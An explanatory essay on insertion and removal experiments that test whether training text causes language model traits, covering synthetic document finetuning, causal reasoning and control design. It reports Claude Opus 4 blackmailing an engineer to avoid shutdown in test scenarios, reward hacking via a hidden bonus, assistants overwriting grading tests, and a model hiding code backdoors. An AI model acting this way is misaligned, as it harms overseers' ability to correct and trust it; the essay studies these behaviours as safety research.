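# Document insertion and removal experiments as tests of where language model dispositions come from

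## What insertion and removal experiments are

Document insertion and removal experiments test which parts of a language model's training text produce its behaviour. Researchers change the text, train the model again and measure the result. In an insertion experiment, they might add thousands of invented news articles reporting that AI assistants cheat on coding tests, then compare the resulting model with one given the same number of articles on the same topic without that claim. In a removal experiment, they might filter every document about AI out of the training text, train a model on the rest, and compare it with one trained on all of the text.

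The behaviour studied is usually a disposition, or trait, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Examples include sycophancy, which means flattering users, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Developers seldom intend such traits and often cannot tell where they came from.

In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's short public account, *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), lists three explanations that the company considered. Training meant to make the model well-behaved might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Another part of the later training,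 such as the part that builds skills, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how an AI behaves. Kutasov and colleagues largely settled on the last explanation and thought that the model had "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes broader wording from Anthropic: "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

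The claim that the trait predates the safety training and the claim that a particular kind of text produced it are not equally well supported. In support of the second claim, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs and found that it misbehaved less, so stories can change the trait. But good examples might counteract a bad tendency whatever its source, so the result leaves open whether the older stories caused it. A more direct test would be to remove the science fiction from the training data and train the model again.

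### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous quantity of general text from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its internal weights to make the actual next token more probable. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that still uses plain documents but draws on a chosen or higher-quality mix.

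The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is the start of a conversation with an AI assistant, the model writes what such an assistant would plausibly say next, based on its training text. Post-training turns the base model into a dependable assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example conversations; preference training, in which it learns from pairs of responses where one is labeled as better; and reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own responses and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

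The amount of text used at each stage of training matters when tracing where a trait came from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline that is small by commercial standards but has the usual structure: 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining, then about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs. Fine-tuning on conversations made up less than 1% of the tokens. Its share of the effect could be larger, since post-training aims directly at the assistant's behaviour and most web text has nothing to do with it. Still, the model has trained on a great deal of text before anyone starts to shape its conduct.

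Researchers can intervene at any of these stages. For insertion, they generally use synthetic documents, texts that another model has written to look like ordinary pretraining material: articles, papers, stories, forum posts. The cheapest method is to continue training an existing model on these documents. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* calls this step synthetic document fine-tuning, now usually spelled "finetuning" and abbreviated SDF. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning in using documents instead of conversations between a user and an assistant. To remove text from pretraining, however, researchers have to pretrain a new model without it, because they can't filter out text that a model has already learned from.

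### Out-of-context reasoning

Inserting an article stating that AI assistants cheat into a model's training data teaches the model to predict similar articles. It isn't obvious that this should also make the model cheat on a coding test when the article isn't in the prompt.

The proposed answer is out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text available to the model as it responds. One example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers correctly without writing out any steps has presumably combined two facts that it learned separately. It may combine them while computing its answer, or it may have partly combined them during training.

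Insertion experiments train a model on facts about how some AI system behaves, then test whether the model uses those facts in its own behaviour. The first demonstrations, in 2023, used models that are now very weak. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. One of them, Pangolin, answered every question in German. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, on descriptions of the chatbots, but included no examples of their replies. Then they gave the model a question in English, asked for Pangolin's reply, and checked whether it was in German.

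When the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved as described in at most 6% of cases, against 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Larger models did better. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to link two separate documents ("Latent AI makes Pangolin" and "Pangolin answers in German"). The best score on this version was 9%. Even the smallest models, given enough data, could recall a chatbot's habit when tested on recall alone. A model may therefore have absorbed an inserted claim completely and still show no change in behaviour.

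Berglund and colleagues then ran what amounts to a small insertion experiment on reward hacking. They fine-tuned one model on all the chatbot descriptions and a second on the same material without anything about Pangolin. Both then went through reinforcement learning on a task of writing film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompt was in English and gave no hint of the bonus. The model trained without the Pangolin documents never found the bonus, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The model trained with them was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. Less than a tenth of the fine-tuning data differed between the two. The descriptions only had to make German likely enough for the model to try it, because the reward then reinforced it. Text about a behaviour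 can therefore matter even where its direct effect is small, if later training rewards that behaviour.

In the German experiments, nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the descriptions. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested whether a model would follow descriptions or example conversations when the two conflicted. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, on conversations in which the assistant always declined to give medical advice about a body part but helped with broken objects such as chairs. The data also included plain statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts, which the researchers had kept out of the conversations, and statements that it should refuse to help with certain objects.

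Since helpful replies began with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry", Meinke and Evans could measure the pull of the statements as a change in log-odds:

shift = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with the statements − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign wherever the statements called for refusal, so a positive number always means a shift in the stated direction. Over 20 repetitions, the average shift was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. They compare this to the chance of answering "Sure" rising from 1% to 3%, though by their own formula a shift of 0.58 raises 1% to a little under 2%. Either way, the model still refused almost every time. Further checks on a different task ruled out the simple explanation that the model was matching words in the prompt to words in the statements. On that task, the effect also grew surprisingly little as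 model size increased from 330 million to 175 billion parameters.

By the end of 2023, there was evidence that statements in training text can change a model's behaviour, but that the change can be tiny when examples contradict the statements. This is a concern for insertion experiments because post-training consists largely of examples. However, the 2023 numbers are a poor guide to present models because, as Evans notes, GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at combining separately learned facts.

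### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

If models act on what they have learned about AI systems, then the content of that material matters for safety. The internet holds many stories, essays and research papers in which AIs deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, hypothesizes that when a capable model learns to predict essays warning that advanced AI will want the wrong things, it becomes more likely to want them itself. People who write about the danger would then be unintentionally contributing to it.

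Turner proposed testing this idea in three steps, each worth taking only if the previous one gave a positive signal: build a dataset and use it to measure existing models, compare remedies at a small scale, then have an industry laboratory try the remedies at full scale. Turner told the news site Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

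Observing existing models can hardly show where their dispositions come from. Practically every large model has been trained on the same internet text, including science fiction, so there is no existing group of models trained without science fiction to compare against. A model's resemblance to a fictional AI also proves little. A system that resists being shut down might be imitating HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it might equally have inferred that it cannot finish its task once it is off.

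Some readers of the post doubted that the source of the tendency would matter for long. Raemon, for example, expected a sufficiently capable AI to rediscover deception however carefully its developers had cleaned the training text. Turner replied that the concern was inclination, not knowledge, since a model may know what deception is without having learned that AIs like itself deceive. This seems right, and it makes the claim testable, because researchers can check what a model knows separately from what it does. But it doesn't answer Raemon's further guess that early inclinations will count for little in systems far more capable than people.

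Another reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it became worse. Turner thought that "quite similar evidence" already existed, and was more interested in whether the effect would stay strong when such text was scattered through a pretraining mixture. By then, Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned models on documents about reward hacking. Tice and colleagues later tested the question in pretraining, by both inserting and removing documents.

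### Descriptions, demonstrations and backward attribution

Meinke and Evans's distinction between descriptions and demonstrations applies to all of this work. A description states that AI assistants overwrite the tests that grade their code. A demonstration is a transcript in which an assistant does it. Imitation is enough to explain why a model trained on demonstrations starts to overwrite tests, but a model that does so after training on descriptions alone must have turned a claim into behavior. Descriptions can also supply reasons that demonstrations leave unclear. Someone who always picks cream cheese over Brie may care about price or about buying American, and the choices alone don't reveal which. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses documents to supply the reason and conversations to supply the choices. Fiction falls between the two categories. A story about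 a scheming computer is not a chat transcript, but it shows an AI acting step by step, so a model could learn from it as a description or as a demonstration.

Insertion and removal are forward experiments, in which researchers change the training text and then measure the model. Backward attribution starts from a finished model and estimates which training examples contributed most to a given output. Its best-known tools are influence functions, which estimate how the output would have changed if a particular example had carried more or less weight in training. They don't require training the full model a second time, but they only estimate a difference that researchers could observe directly in a forward experiment.

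Turner's essay cited an influence-function result in which a model had expressed a wish to stay in operation, and the method pointed to a script featuring HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen, commenting on Turner's post, looked up the second most influential passage, which describes a man dying of thirst who sits facing a snake and cannot get away. The passage doesn't mention AI, and Schoen took this as a sign that the model would understand self-preservation without fiction about machines. A filter for text about AI would remove the HAL script but keep the passage about the man and the snake. A removal experiment can measure whether a model trained on the remaining text still resists being switched off.

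## Choosing the causal claim: sufficient, necessary or contributing

Suppose a model trained without any text about AI still resists being switched off. That would show that stories about AI are not necessary for the behaviour. It would leave open whether such stories make the behaviour more common, and whether enough of them could produce it in a model that would otherwise lack it. Before building a dataset, researchers have to decide which of these claims to test, because each needs a different comparison.

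A text is sufficient for a trait if adding it produces the trait. It is necessary if the trait does not arise without it. It contributes if it changes how strong the trait is.

### The insertion effect and the removal effect

Let S(D) be the trait score of a model trained on text D, for instance the percentage of test runs in which the model blackmails someone, and let C be the full training corpus. An insertion experiment adds documents A about the behaviour. The comparison model gets control documents A₀, which resemble A in amount, style and topic but lack the claim under test:

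insertion effect = E[S(C + A)] − E[S(C + A₀)]

A removal experiment takes out a category of text K and puts the same amount of other text F in its place, so that both models train for equally long:

removal effect = E[S(C)] − E[S(C − K + F)]

In both formulas, a positive number means the text raised the trait. E is the average over training seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the documents. Two models trained on the same text with different seeds can score differently, so comparing one model trained with the text to one trained without it can't separate the text's effect from chance.

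An insertion effect shows that a text can strengthen a trait at the dose and training stage the researchers chose. It doesn't show that similar text did so in an existing model. That model's training data may have contained far less of it, or the text may have come early and been followed by much other material. The text is also sufficient only in combination with what the model has already learned. Berglund and colleagues could get GPT-3 to answer in German by training it on descriptions of a German-speaking chatbot, but only because it already knew German.

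A removal effect is evidence about whether a category of documents is necessary for a disposition, but only for the corpus and training recipe tested. A category that matters in a small corpus may be unnecessary in a larger one, where other documents contain the same ideas. Post-training can also hide a category's effect on the base model, since the removal effect is zero if post-training suppresses the trait completely.

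Trait scores vary by degree, but "sufficient" and "necessary" are all-or-nothing terms. If removing a category of documents lowers the blackmail rate from 40% to 25%, the category contributed to the behavior. It would be necessary only if removing it lowered the rate to about zero, which rarely happens.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of the removal experiment that takes less computation. The researchers go back to a saved copy of a partly trained model, edit the relevant documents in the next batch of text, and repeat only that stretch of training. To test whether a model learned the capital of France from documents that mention both Paris and France, a researcher could edit those documents so that the two names no longer appear together. The model keeps whatever it learned from earlier batches, so the comparison measures only what this stretch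 adds. Nadkarni and colleagues count any measurable change as a causal effect, even if the behaviour persists and has other causes. In their tests on factual knowledge and gender bias, the documents they selected did not fully explain the model's behaviour. Most insertion and removal experiments likewise show only that documents contribute to a behaviour, not that they are necessary or sufficient for it.

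### When either of two kinds of text is enough

A removal effect of zero is easy to misread as evidence that the removed text has no influence. In an invented example, a model is trained on two categories of text: stories about machines that resist being shut down, and stories about people who blackmail their employers to keep their jobs. The model blackmails in 40% of test runs. A model trained on either category alone also does so in 40%, and a model trained on neither does so in 10%.

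Removing both the machine stories and the human stories lowers the blackmail rate by 30 points, but removing only one category changes nothing, because the other still produces the full 40%. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has more than one cause and each would have been enough without the others. If one team removes only the machine stories and another removes only the human stories, both will find no change, and readers of the two papers may well conclude, wrongly, that fiction has nothing to do with blackmail.

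The same numbers at the top and bottom are compatible with quite different relations between the two categories:

| Training text | Either category is enough | The effects add up | Both categories are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Machine stories only | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Human stories only | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Effect of removing one category | 0 points | 15 points | 30 points |
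| Effect of removing both | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |

Removing both categories has an effect of 30 points in every column, so that comparison can't distinguish between the columns. When both categories are needed, removing either one alone also has an effect of 30 points, and the two effects add up to 60, twice the total effect. So we can't, in general, attribute one share of a trait to one kind of text and the rest to another.

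A little algebra shows which runs the researchers need. Let M be 1 if the corpus contains the machine stories and 0 if it doesn't, and let H do the same for the human stories. Any pattern of four scores fits the equation

score = b + m·M + h·H + j·M·H

where b is the score with neither category, m and h are the effects of each category on its own, and j is the interaction, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum. Removing the machine stories from the full corpus measures m + j. Adding them to a corpus that has neither category measures m alone. In the overdetermined case, m is 30 and j is −30, so the removal gives 0 and the insertion gives 30, and both results are correct. An insertion into the ordinary corpus would fail too if the human stories had already pushed the trait as high as it goes.

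The equation has four unknowns, so finding them takes a two-by-two design with four corpora: one with both categories, one with each alone, and one with neither. The estimate of j combines four averages instead of two, which doubles its variance for the same number of seeds per corpus. To measure j as precisely as a simple difference, researchers need twice as many seeds on each of twice as many corpora, or four times as many training runs. With five categories, a complete design would need 32 corpora.

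A team that can't do this could remove both categories first. If the score falls, the team can restore one category at a time to see which brings the trait back. If the score doesn't fall, the team can usually stop, although a category that raises the trait might be cancelling out one that lowers it. No design rules out a substitute that nobody has thought of, so a null result from a removal experiment always leaves open the possibility that something else in the corpus produced the trait in place of the removed documents.

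### Mackie's conditions

Philosophers had worked on this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor was it sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie's answer is that the short-circuit was "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". The initials give the name INUS condition. In symbols, the fire occurs if and only if

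(A and X) or Y

where A is the short-circuit, X is everything else that has to be in place for the short-circuit to start a fire, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start.

Training text fits this scheme well. If A is a set of stories about scheming machines, X includes the ability to write a threatening email, a test scenario that gives the model a chance to send one, and safety training that fails to prevent it. Y is every other route to the same behaviour, such as the stories about human blackmailers.

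Mackie breaks the statement "A caused P" into four claims: A is at least an INUS condition of P (an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition), A was present, the other conditions in that sufficient set were present, and no sufficient set without A was present. An insertion experiment supports the first claim, and searching the corpus can show the second. Only a removal experiment tests the fourth, and people who infer "these stories caused it" from "these stories can cause blackmail" have skipped that test.

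The last of the four claims fails in cases of overdetermination. In Mackie's examples, lightning and a tramp's cigarette set a barn alight at the same moment, and two bullets from a firing squad hit a man in the heart together. Neither bullet was necessary for the man's death, but at least one of them had to hit him. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause is unclear in such cases and that people are free to adopt a rule. A developer who wants to get rid of the trait doesn't need a rule, because they have to deal with both factors either way.

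Another of Mackie's cases is more awkward for removal experiments. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organization would have sent others to do it. Mackie holds that Smith and Jones still caused the crime. A model might similarly pick up a habit from machine stories when it has them, and from human stories only when the machine stories are missing. Removing the machine stories would then have zero effect, even though they were the only source of the habit in the model that people actually use. Influence functions, which start from the finished model, are at least meant to measure what produced the habit in that model.

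Mackie also points out that a causal question makes sense only within a "causal field", the range of cases being compared. "What causes influenza?" may mean why some people catch it and others don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus catch it. The virus can't be the answer to the second question, because everyone in the comparison was exposed to it. Similarly, a pretraining corpus can't explain a difference between two models that were both trained on it.

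### Pearl's probabilities

Mackie's conditions are either met or not met, whereas trait scores are rates. In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives definitions that work with rates. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a case where both the cause and the effect occurred, the effect would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, adding the cause would have produced the effect. PN depends on whether other processes could have sustained the effect. Removal experiments roughly correspond to PN and insertion experiments to PS.

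Neither quantity follows directly from an experiment, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause. An experiment gives only two rates: p₁, how often the effect occurs with the cause, and p₀, how often it occurs without. Pearl proves that these confine PN to a range:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Each test run in the invented example counts as a case. For both categories of story together, p₁ is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.10, so PN lies between 0.75 and 1. That is, at least three quarters of the blackmail would not have happened without the stories. If we assume that the stories never prevent blackmail that would otherwise occur, which Pearl calls monotonicity, PN is exactly 0.75 and PS is 0.30/0.90, or one third.

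With the human stories left in, the rate is 0.40 whether or not the machine stories are removed, so PN can be anything from 0 to 1. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates this with a player who wins a dollar by correctly guessing a coin toss. Either guess wins half the time, so the choice has no average effect, yet every winner would have lost by guessing the other way. Likewise, removing the machine stories could change individual runs in both directions and still have an average effect of zero. Assuming monotonicity would rule this out and put PN at 0, but that assumption isn't safe for text about dangerous AI, which might encourage misbehavior in some scenarios and help a model recognize a test in others.

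The 2019 paper also explains why people call the match the cause of a fire and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Striking a match is very likely to be sufficient because there is nearly always oxygen, while adding oxygen to a room is very unlikely to be sufficient because there is seldom a lit match. Much of a language model's training text is like the oxygen, in that a behavior requires it but adding it is unlikely to produce the behavior. For example, a model could hardly blackmail anyone if its training text included nothing about secrets, threats or email, but a removal experiment that proved this would tell developers little about why a model that can blackmail someone does so.

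### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed

Anthropic was trying to explain blackmail by its existing Claude 4 models, so it had to show more than what effects a text can have. Kutasov and colleagues favour gaps in the safety training over their two other hypotheses, badly aimed rewards and bad generalization. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools, whereas in the blackmail test it acted on its own and could send emails.

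Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, changing only the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high for Claude. They interpret this to mean that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model partly stopped acting as this character when it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

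They then tried to change what the model falls back on. They had a base model write stories about superintelligent AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with one trained only on the transcripts. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in tests that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, even though the stories were not about those situations. In a later experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to a larger set of documents about the constitution cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

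Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off during reinforcement learning in a scaled-down version of the company's post-training.

The broader wording about internet text that portrays AI as evil comes from a statement Anthropic posted on X in May 2026. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports that the company believed such text was "the original source" of the behaviour. Futurism's *Blame Game* also quotes the next sentence, in which Anthropic said that post-training "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better."

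There is good evidence that the tendency existed before reinforcement learning. In one comparison, models with only light fine-tuning on chats already blackmailed in over 60% of runs. However, those chats came from a production reinforcement learning run, so they could have carried over something from a fully trained model. The main reinforcement learning runs also used environments aimed at harmlessness, so they test for faulty safety rewards better than for bad generalization from training in skills such as coding.

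The evidence that stories about evil AI are the origin is much weaker. The inserted stories described good AIs, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of stories about bad ones. It also lacked control documents, because the comparison model skipped the document stage. To know whether the AI's good conduct made the difference, researchers would need a third model trained on 14 million tokens of stories with no well-behaved AI in them. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which features of the stories matter.

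Even with perfect controls, finding training data that fixes a behaviour does not show what caused it. In the same research, training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in these tests from 22% to about 1%, but this does not show that the blackmail came from reading bad advice.

Other sources in the pretraining text would explain the results about as well. A model that has read thousands of thrillers may have learned that when an email reveals an affair early on, somebody will use it. It may be imitating a desperate employee rather than a rogue computer. Or it may be reasoning from the goal in its instructions. In one transcript, the model wrote that its purpose was to serve American interests and that it could no longer do so once decommissioned. Such written reasoning may not reflect what drove the choice, but the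 argument doesn't depend on any story about AI. The name test can't separate these possibilities because it shows only that the model fell back on behavior worse than Claude's, not which text that behavior came from.

Kutasov and colleagues can fairly reply that they hedged the claim about science fiction in their technical account, and that the statement on X begins with "We believe". They also made a risky prediction. If the model's picture of how AIs behave drives the blackmail, then stories that improve that picture should reduce the blackmail, even if they never mention it. The stories did reduce it, which an explanation that relies only on reasoning about goals does not obviously predict. The result should therefore raise confidence that expectations about AI characters matter, and to a lesser extent that the behavior originates in science fiction.

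They can add that a developer may not need to know the origin of the behavior, and Mackie's causal field supports them. Among models with the same pretraining text, safety training separates those that blackmail from those that don't, so the gap in safety training is rightly called the cause. If the models instead had the same safety training but different pretraining text, the cause might be science fiction. Anthropic can act on the gap without settling where the behavior originated, but the statement on X was about its origin.

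To settle the question, someone would have to pretrain a model with the text about evil AI replaced, give it the same post-training as Claude 4, and run the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues have run a similar removal experiment on a much smaller model. A lower blackmail rate would show that the text contributed. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret and would call for the two-by-two design, with stories of human blackmail as the other category. If the rate then fell only when both categories were removed, either one alone would have been enough to produce the blackmail.

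## Writing the documents to insert and the control documents

An insertion experiment needs two sets of documents, one that states the claim being tested and one that serves as a control. Each set usually contains thousands of documents, so researchers have another language model write them.

### From a short description to a training corpus

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure that most later work adapts. They used it to teach models false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. With two additions from later papers, it goes as follows:

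1. Researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It covers background and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, would a year still be the same length?
2. A language model breaks the description down into key facts.
3. For each fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and forum threads, and then specific ideas for each type.
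4. It writes several documents for each idea, with the full description in its prompt.
5. It critiques and rewrites each document, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]".
6. Researchers filter out documents that are incoherent or off topic.
7. They mix the remaining documents with ordinary web text and train a model to predict the mixture token by token.

The filter comes from *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), and the web text comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

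Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents, but sometimes used as few as 10,000 or as many as 80,000. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000, each about 500 tokens long (20 million tokens in total), and added 40,000 web pages. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, reached a similar number of tokens with about 9,600 longer documents. They advise generating and reading about five documents first, then correcting the description and prompts before generating more.

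The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the documents greatly strengthened the model's belief. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, they had not given the description to the model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Rewriting had mostly been fixing those contradictions, and it helped only modestly once they fixed the bug.

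For larger corpora, the main difficulty is variety. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred document types and split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype together, so that it could avoid repeating itself. They prompted it to write critical and neutral documents about Claude's constitution as well as favourable ones, and to leave out dates, author names and invented facts about the world, since these add little and can contradict what the model has already learned.

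### Measuring whether the model believes the claim

Before testing a disposition, researchers need to know whether the model "believes" the claim, which in this literature means that it behaves as though the claim were true in a wide range of situations. Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways.

The researchers test generality by checking whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. They might ask a model trained on the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they tell the model that it has just been trained on something false, ask it to find the errors in a text that asserts the claim, or have another model argue against the claim for four turns. To measure internal representation, they use a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements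 from false ones using the model's internal activations.

Slocum and colleagues inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Most passed all three kinds of test, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were fragile. Just stating a claim in the prompt also changed how the model performed related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

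In a stricter version of the probe test, the researchers trained a probe specifically to detect inserted falsehoods. The probe could have succeeded just by detecting material from synthetic documents, so they also inserted 20 true facts in the same way. It still detected most of the false claims, missing only highly plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended.

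A model can also act on an inserted claim that it recognizes as false. Wang and colleagues inserted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore" comment. When asked to compare this claim with the truth, the model recognized it as false. Yet when its instructions told it to hide backdoors in code, it sometimes put "ignore" comments in that code. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which replicates some of this work, calls the metrics the core problem, since models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs. A belief test is still useful in experiments on dispositions. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the test helps to show whether the model failed to learn the claim or learned it without acting on it.

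### Which features of the documents matter

To find out what makes documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, inconsistent and full of placeholders. They had Claude revise them with a different aim each time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context and stating the claim more directly each increased belief substantially. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

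Credible sources made no difference either. Belief stayed the same when the researchers replaced every person and institution in the documents with famous ones, replaced them with believable invented ones, or removed them all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues found that models learned true recent news about as well from synthetic documents as from real articles with the same number of tokens.

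How much it helps to vary the documents depends on the test. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Variety hardly mattered on direct questions about the claim, but it helped a great deal on tests of indirect consequences, where paraphrases of the universe context did much worse than varied documents. Wang and colleagues had found that a million tokens of paraphrases worked about as well as a million tokens of documents, but they tested this by presenting both versions of the fact and asking which was true, so the two results are compatible. A disposition is closer to an indirect consequence, so experiments on dispositions probably need varied documents.

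Insertion also requires enough text. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents and found that belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible claims. For the implausible claim about "ignore" comments, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief from 80% to 50%. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

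These results concern isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues warn that larger systems of belief, or beliefs about values, may behave differently. Changing a model's character seems to take more text. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25% with more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about the constitution, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Their smaller corpora had a slightly different mix of documents, so size alone may not explain the trend.

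### Choosing what the documents describe

A document can report what AIs do, report what people reward them for, or tell a story that shows an AI acting. The choice affects what a positive result means. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about rewards. To rule out imitation, the researchers checked that their documents described only the rewards. A test of whether depictions of AI shape a model's character would have to include what AIs do. Researchers could use separate corpora of reports and stories to see which has the effect.

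Documents may name the model or discuss AIs in general. Naming the model connects the documents more directly to its own behaviour, but the model may learn the claim as a fact about somebody else. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. General documents are also the fairer test of whether a disposition comes from science fiction, because old stories about rogue computers don't mention Claude.

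Kutasov and colleagues added fiction to their corpus because it can narrate a character's reasons and feelings. But control documents are harder to write for fiction than for articles. A writer can reverse an article's claim in a sentence, but reversing an AI's conduct in a story may change the whole plot, including how much conflict and danger it contains.

Researchers could also put the claim into chat transcripts. Slocum and colleagues found that this worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies, as is usual. Kutasov and colleagues got better factual recall from documents than from chats. They suggest that training on chats may teach the model that the assistant makes things up about the topic. Chats also demonstrate how an assistant talks, which is a further drawback in an experiment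 on dispositions.

Finally, researchers have to decide how prominent to make the inserted material. A model trained only on synthetic documents tends to mention their subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing the documents with web text and starting every synthetic document with the same short tag. They masked the tag, so the model received it as input but wasn't trained to predict it. The model learned to associate the tag with the subject and was less likely to mention the subject elsewhere.

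Højmark and Scheurer had the opposite problem. Their models could recall the inserted facts but often didn't use them in tests, so they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web text. These changes make an effect easier to find, but such concentrated training is a poor imitation of pretraining, where stories about AI are scattered among billions of other documents. An effect that appears only under concentrated training is weak evidence about where an existing model got its disposition.

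### What each kind of control document rules out

Suppose the inserted documents report that AI coding assistants overwrite the tests that grade their code, and the trained model then does this more often. Researchers could write several kinds of control document:

| Control documents | Example | Rival explanation excluded | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text of equal length | Articles about gardening | Any extra training on documents would have had this effect | Whether the topic mattered or the claim |
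| Same topic, without the claim | Articles about how coding assistants run tests | The documents only made tests more salient | Whether the wording of the claim was enough |
| Same topic, opposite claim | Articles reporting that assistants leave tests alone | Exposure to the topic and its keywords | Which of the two claims changed the model |
| The claim, mentioned and denied | Articles debunking a rumour that assistants overwrite tests | Exposure to the words of the claim itself | Whether the model learned the denial |

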